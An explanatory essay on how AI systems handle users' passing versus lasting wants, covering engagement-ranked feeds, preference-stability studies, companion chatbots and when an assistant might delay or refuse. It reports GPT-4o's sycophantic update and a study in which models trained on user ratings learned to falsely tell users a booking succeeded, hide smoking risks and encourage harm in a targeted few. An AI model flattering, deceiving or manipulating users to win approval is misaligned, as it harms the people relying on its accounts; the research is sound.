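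Whoever writes the norm for a case like Alice's must again choose between her earlier and later selves. If the latest instruction always wins, the norm favours the later Alice, who wants a burger, and Alice can't bind herself at all. If the assistant must refuse until the next day, the norm favours the earlier Alice for one night. If Alice decides at the start whether she may cancel her instruction, her earlier self has the final say over how much power the later one gets.

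Role norms therefore still require the choice, but they change who makes it and when. People can settle a norm openly in advance and give reasons for it, and Alice can know what her assistant will do before she relies on it. They can also choose different norms for burgers and for gambling, without needing one formula that works for both. Carroll and colleagues take some hope from how often people help one another acceptably without a general theory of changing selves. People are able to do this largely because they have norms of this kind.

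The negotiations could go wrong. *Position* (2026) agrees that AI systems should not simply match preferences, but objects that a process of agreement among people with bad values may endorse those values. It proposes a minimum standard that no agreement could override. Alice might need such a minimum even if nobody's values were especially bad. Most users may want an assistant that does what they say at once, and food delivery companies would have no reason to disagree. They could easily settle on a norm that left Alice with no way to ask her assistant to refuse a request.

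## How AI systems distinguish passing from lasting wants in practice

A company that trains an AI system on its users' behaviour has to collect that behaviour at particular moments, so it favours what users want at those moments over what they want at other times, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose a woman opens a video app at ten at night to watch one clip about pruning roses, and is still watching at midnight. Her clicks and viewing times reflect what she wanted while she was watching. If the app asks her the next day whether she wants more evenings like that, she will be calmer when she answers, but she won't have to act on what she says.

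Social media companies rely mainly on engagement. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. Chatbot developers also use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which a user can give right after reading an answer, before she has acted on it. Her stated goals and remembered instructions were given earlier, and nobody may have checked since then whether they still hold. A less obvious signal is whether she returns the next day, because she decides that before the first video has started. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender system by Agarwal and colleagues that judges whether its recommendations fit users' reflective preferences by modeling when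 they return.

None of these signals always shows whether a preference is settled. The woman may click on a song she has loved for thirty years, and she may have typed her instruction while angry.

### When longer sessions make people worse off

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) explains how a company that only wants to make its users happy can make them worse off by learning from what they do. The paper compares the company to a host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take the bowl away.

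In their model, a user sees items one after another, and either impulse or reflection can keep her watching. With probability *p*, an item appeals to her impulses and she goes on to the next without considering whether to stop. Otherwise she decides on reflection. After each item, there is a probability *q* that she is still interested on reflection, and once she has lost interest she gets nothing more from the session. While she is interested, each item is worth *v* to her on average. Each item also costs her *W*, the value of whatever else she could have done with the time. If she visits at all, the averages are

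Items watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

The first term in each formula covers the items she watches while she is still interested. The second covers those she watches on impulse when she would rather stop. The table gives some results for *v* = 2 and *W* = 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
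| More compulsive | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

The second and third feeds both lengthen her session from five items to eight, but one makes her better off and the other makes her worse off. A company that sees only session length can't tell which it has built. With the last feed she would watch 14 items and lose 4 overall, so she stays away. By raising *p* alone, the company can lengthen her session to at most ten items, when *p* is 5/6 and the app does her no good. If the company raises *p* any further, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues offer this as an explanation of why some of the heaviest users suddenly delete their accounts.

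A feed can become more enjoyable as it becomes harder to leave, so impulse does not always work against her. If raising *p* to 0.5 also raised *v* to 2.5, she would watch six items and her welfare would rise from 5 to 6.5. At a *p* of 0.9 and a *v* of 2.9, she would watch 14 items, but her welfare would be only 0.5. Her welfare would first rise and then fall as her sessions got longer, so longer sessions would not reliably indicate that she was better off.

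The model treats the user's reflective preferences as her real ones, as economists do when they apply the long-run criterion to Nora's drinking. Sugden could object that an unplanned evening of videos may be as good as his unplanned day at the beach. The model also assumes that the user knows how her visits usually go. Many young smokers wrongly expected to stop within five years, and a user who misjudges her own habits in the same way might keep opening the very compulsive feed. She would lose 4 each time, and the company would see only that she was watching more than ever.

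### A feed ranked by what people say they want

Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter showed people with what they said they wanted to see. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. As a baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, since people had chosen those accounts themselves. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they described the author's emotions and their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

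The researchers measured differences in standard deviations, based on how much the answers about the baseline tweets varied. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a moderate one. Tweets in the engagement-ranked feed expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies (0.24). After reading them, people felt angrier (0.27) but slightly happier (0.12), and thought worse of their political opponents (0.17).

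People preferred the political tweets in the baseline to those Twitter picked, by 0.18. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred Twitter's selection, by 0.06. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted, though a passable one for other tweets.

In an exploratory analysis, the researchers built a third feed from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that each person most wanted to see. It contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement-ranked feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. Attacks on the reader's own side were rarer, but attacks on the other side were about as common, even though people had time to consider whether they wanted to see each tweet.

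The third feed had only about twenty tweets to draw on, and Twitter's engagement ranking had picked half of them. A larger pool might have included polite tweets from opponents that people would have welcomed. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than American Twitter users in general. Their answers were more deliberate than clicks, but a person working through a long online survey is hardly engaged in calm, informed reflection. The researchers didn't ask about the same tweets again a month later, so we don't know how many of the stated preferences would have lasted.

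### Moral judgements that change within days

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people the same questions repeatedly to learn what happens when developers train an AI system on moral judgements that vary over time. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including how many years of life each patient would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they drank, and whether they had committed violent crimes.

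Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks and 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The results come from these 404. Only 132 people completed all five sessions, which took a little over eight days on average. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that people would not recognise them.

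On average, participants departed from their own usual answer 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent on the easiest pairs, in which seven of the eight features favoured the same patient. Random noise alone could explain that range, since a woman who always prefers tea but answers wrongly a tenth of the time would fall within it. Keswani and colleagues argue that noise is not the whole explanation, because people were less consistent when their other choices suggested that they found a pair difficult. But random slips would also change more answers in close cases, where a small error is enough to reverse the choice.

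The researchers also looked for changes in how people decided. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session, then checked how often the models from different sessions made the same predictions for new pairs of patients. Agreement declined as the time between sessions grew, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

They then divided participants at the median on each measure. Answers and models were both steady for 147 people and both unsteady for 153. Another 49 gave steady answers while their models changed, and 55 gave unsteady answers while their models stayed much the same.

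AI models predicted the choices of unsteady people less accurately. One kind of neural network, trained separately on each person's choices, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. The gap was 5 points for a version of the language model GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors for every group.

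Random errors in a person's answers limit how well even a perfect model can match them, as they do for a daughter predicting her father's wishes, so these gaps don't show that the AI models missed a real change of mind. A stronger sign of change appeared when the researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For three of the four training sessions, errors for the most unsteady group rose as participants answered more questions, and noise alone would not produce a steady rise. However, the researchers had put people in this group partly because the models trained on their answers changed between sessions, so some of the rise follows from how they defined the group.

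Keswani and colleagues think an AI system should follow a change in someone's preferences that comes from reflection or experience, and ignore one that comes from tiredness or inattention. This rule is hard to apply even to their own results. People with steady answers relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later choices, or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features, in which case their earlier choices are better evidence. Participants who kept using many features and contradicting themselves may not have formed a view yet, so the researchers suggest asking them about more cases. If such a person instead treats each case as complicated, developers could follow her current choices and point out where they conflict.

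Existing technical methods suit different explanations of why a person's choices change. Some give more weight to recent choices, which makes sense if she is learning. If she was only tired, such a method would mistake what she chose for a lasting change in what she wants. Other methods reduce the influence of erratic choices, which makes sense if she is making mistakes but would preserve her old view if she had really changed her mind.

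The researchers conclude that developers need to know people's reasons as well as their choices. That would help, but the reasons people give can mislead too. Participants who finished all five sessions rated how much each feature had influenced them. The ratings matched the choices least well among the people with the steadiest answers, who relied on few features but reported that more had mattered. Perhaps they described how they thought they ought to decide. If so, a developer would have to choose between the views they stated and the views they acted on, even though neither was changing.

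### Training a chatbot to please

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update, which had made the chatbot sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

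OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and the company changed several things at once, so we can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings.

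The tests before release had a similar weakness. A small group of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' reactions. It later called that the wrong decision. A user who has just read that her plan is brilliant may well press the thumbs-up button. She won't learn whether the plan was good until much later, when no one is asking her to rate the conversation.

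OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured it. The company promised to add such tests and to hold back releases over problems with a model's behaviour, even when users' ratings were good. A rule about users' lasting interests has little effect if developers train and test the model on users' immediate reactions.

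OpenAI also said it would weigh long-term user satisfaction heavily. That should make flattery less rewarding, but it would not rule out an assistant that plays down Alice's worries about her health until she is content with burgers, because Alice would rate that assistant highly a year later.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what can happen when developers train a model on approval alone. They repeatedly trained a small language model on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the users wanted to book a flight, but the booking tool returned an error hidden from them. The model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded, because they rated it before they could find out that it hadn't. In another, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first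 time, such as a cigarette. The model learned to leave out the risks, because the simulated users who went ahead enjoyed it and gave higher ratings.

A seventeen-year-old who asked that model about smoking would get advice suited to how she would feel that evening. The researchers admit that this setting is unrealistic, since few real people try something harmful and come back to rate the advice in the same conversation. But they also found that a model can learn from a small number of users who reward harmful encouragement. In conversations resembling therapy, they made only 2 per cent of users likely to do so and hinted at this in those users' background details. The model learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while treating everyone else properly.

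This makes the problem hard to catch with averages, because 98 users in 100 would have no complaint. Two remedies worked less well than Williams and colleagues had expected. Mixing safety examples into the training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked somewhat better, although in some settings it led to subtler manipulation. All the users were simulated, so the experiments show what this kind of training can teach a model but don't measure how often real people are affected.

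### Liking a chatbot now and living with it later

Studies that follow real people for weeks or months can compare their first impressions with what comes later. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, which ranged in manner from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions, and each person talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

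After the first conversation, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a scale of 0 to 100. By the twentieth, the difference had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the warm versions and come to like the cold ones more than they did at first. They never found the warm versions more helpful. A developer who chose a chatbot's personality from ratings of the first conversation would therefore overestimate the lasting appeal of warmth almost threefold.

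People's attachment developed differently. People who talked with warm versions of the model were sadder when the week's conversations ended, by about 6 points on average. Over the month, sadness grew in every group, slightly faster with the warm versions, while people felt less understood by the model. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting, which also happens in addiction. Four weeks of conversations did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health.

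Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, the model's warmth probably caused these differences. The comparison with addiction is less certain, because most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access to the model. People are often sad to lose something they enjoy without being dependent on it. A month of short daily conversations is also much less than some people's use of companion apps.

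Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, followed people for longer but did not control their behavior. They surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and heard back from 439 of them about a year later. People who had used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still be doing so. This continued use was associated with less in-person time with other people and lower well-being.

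The associations were very small. A difference of one standard deviation in how intensively people used chatbots at the start was associated, through continued use, with a difference of about 0.03 standard deviations in later well-being. Zhang and colleagues also measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they can't show which came first. Someone may be unhappy because their friends have moved away, and talk to a chatbot as a result. Nearly two-thirds of the original group also did not answer the second survey.

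Other evidence has similar limits. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes an earlier study of ChatGPT in which longer use was associated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. That earlier study had no comparison group of non-users. The research so far gives developers good reason to distrust first impressions, but weaker grounds for saying that chatbots make people lonely. It also suggests that how long a want lasts is a poor test of whether satisfying it benefits the person. Many of the Character.AI users had wanted the same thing for a year, with little sign that it had done them good.

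### A budget for changing someone

*Constructive Alignment*, the proposal by Kanwal and Tran, would have developers limit directly how far a system changes its users. One of its five limits is on influence. Let Δ(t) be the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have at time *t* if she uses the system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline, such as no intervention or a human tutor. Developers would set a total budget *B* and a maximum δ, and require that

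Σₜ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every *t*.

The second condition is meant to keep a person's preferences from changing too fast. As written, it only limits how far they may be from the baseline at any time, so a system could shift them the full permitted distance in one afternoon.

The budget also restricts lasting changes more than passing ones. Suppose a cooking assistant shifts a man's preferences by 2 units in the first week, and he still enjoys cooking a year later. The distance remains 2 for 52 weeks, which uses 104 units. If the assistant instead gives him a three-week craze for expensive knives, which shifts his preferences by 10 units, that uses 30. With a budget of 50 and a high enough δ, the rule would allow the craze and forbid the love of cooking. That may be right for manipulation, which is worse when it lasts, but it would also block some of the changes people are most grateful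 for.

It is also hard to measure how much an assistant has changed a particular person. Kirk and colleagues had a baseline because they could compare groups of people who had talked to different versions of the model, or had talked to it only once, but no one can observe how one person would have turned out without her assistant. Group averages could also hide individual changes, since a system that pushed half its users one way and half the other might appear to have changed nobody.

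Kanwal and Tran ran no experiments and present their formulas as a starting point. Two of their ideas don't depend on the formulas. They separate what a system does from how its designers present it, so a company could be responsible for a screen that makes an earlier goal hard to find, even if the model behind it behaves well. They also suggest that requirements should grow with a system's influence, so a companion that someone talks to every night would need much more supervision than a program that books a single train ticket.

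### When a user departs from an earlier instruction

Leila tells her assistant that she is saving £4,000 for a deposit on a flat and asks it to stop her from spending it on anything else. If she later asks it to spend some of the money, the assistant could comply, remind her of what she said, ask whether she has changed her mind, make her wait, or refuse. The best response depends on how much is at stake, whether she can undo the decision, and how likely it is that her earlier wish is the settled one.

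| Response | Stakes | Can she undo it? | Confidence that the earlier wish is settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | Low | Easily | Low |
| Remind her, then comply | Low or moderate | Mostly | Moderate |
| Ask whether she has changed her mind | Moderate | At some cost | Unclear |
| Delay | High | With difficulty | High |
| Refuse | Very high | Hardly at all | Very high, and she asked for refusal |

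In March she wants to buy a pair of trainers for £90, which she can return, so a one-line reminder is enough. Wrongly allowing the purchase or wrongly refusing it wouldn't do her much harm, but if the assistant refused, she would probably buy the trainers on her phone and stop relying on it.

In May, at one in the morning, Leila tells the assistant to bet the whole £4,000 on a football match. She can't undo the bet, and the hour suggests a passing mood. The assistant can reasonably refuse because she asked it in advance to stop her. She can still place the bet herself, so the refusal interferes much less than Howard's sister did when she moved his savings. If Leila had only mentioned the flat and never asked the assistant to stop her, it would have less authority to refuse, though it could still ask her to confirm in the morning.

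In June, Leila's father goes into hospital abroad, and she wants to spend £600 on a flight she can't cancel. The assistant should book it at once, even though the table might suggest a delay because her earlier wish still looks settled after five months of saving and £600 is a lot of money to her. She still wants the flat, but she wasn't thinking of a situation like this in January, and if asked then, she would almost certainly have made an exception. An assistant that considers only how long she has had a wish and how much she would lose by abandoning it would get this case badly wrong.

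The assistant could also be wrong about the January instruction, which may have been the passing wish if she gave it only once, after an evening with a friend who had just bought a house. The assistant would have better evidence that the wish was lasting if she had repeated the instruction, explained it, or returned to it after a lapse. It could also ask her in a quiet week what it should do if she changes her mind. Only about half of the customers in the grocery experiment chose to commit to their orders, so the assistant shouldn't assume that she wants to be held to her plan.

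Outside AI, researchers have tested some forms of delay and refusal, including savings accounts that smokers can't withdraw from and waiting periods for buying guns. For an assistant like Leila's, these responses are still proposals. Kirk and colleagues varied how warm a chatbot was, and Zhang and colleagues followed people who used chatbots as they liked, so neither study shows how people fare with an assistant that sometimes refuses a request. A trial could randomly assign people to assistants that comply, remind or delay, and compare how often people in each group keep to their plans and what they later think of the result.

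The ratings would depend heavily on when the researchers collected them. At one in the morning, Leila would give the refusal a thumbs-down, and a developer who trained on that rating would teach the assistant to place the bet next time. At breakfast she might be relieved that the assistant had refused, or furious if her team had won. By the time she got the keys to the flat, she might have forgotten her request.
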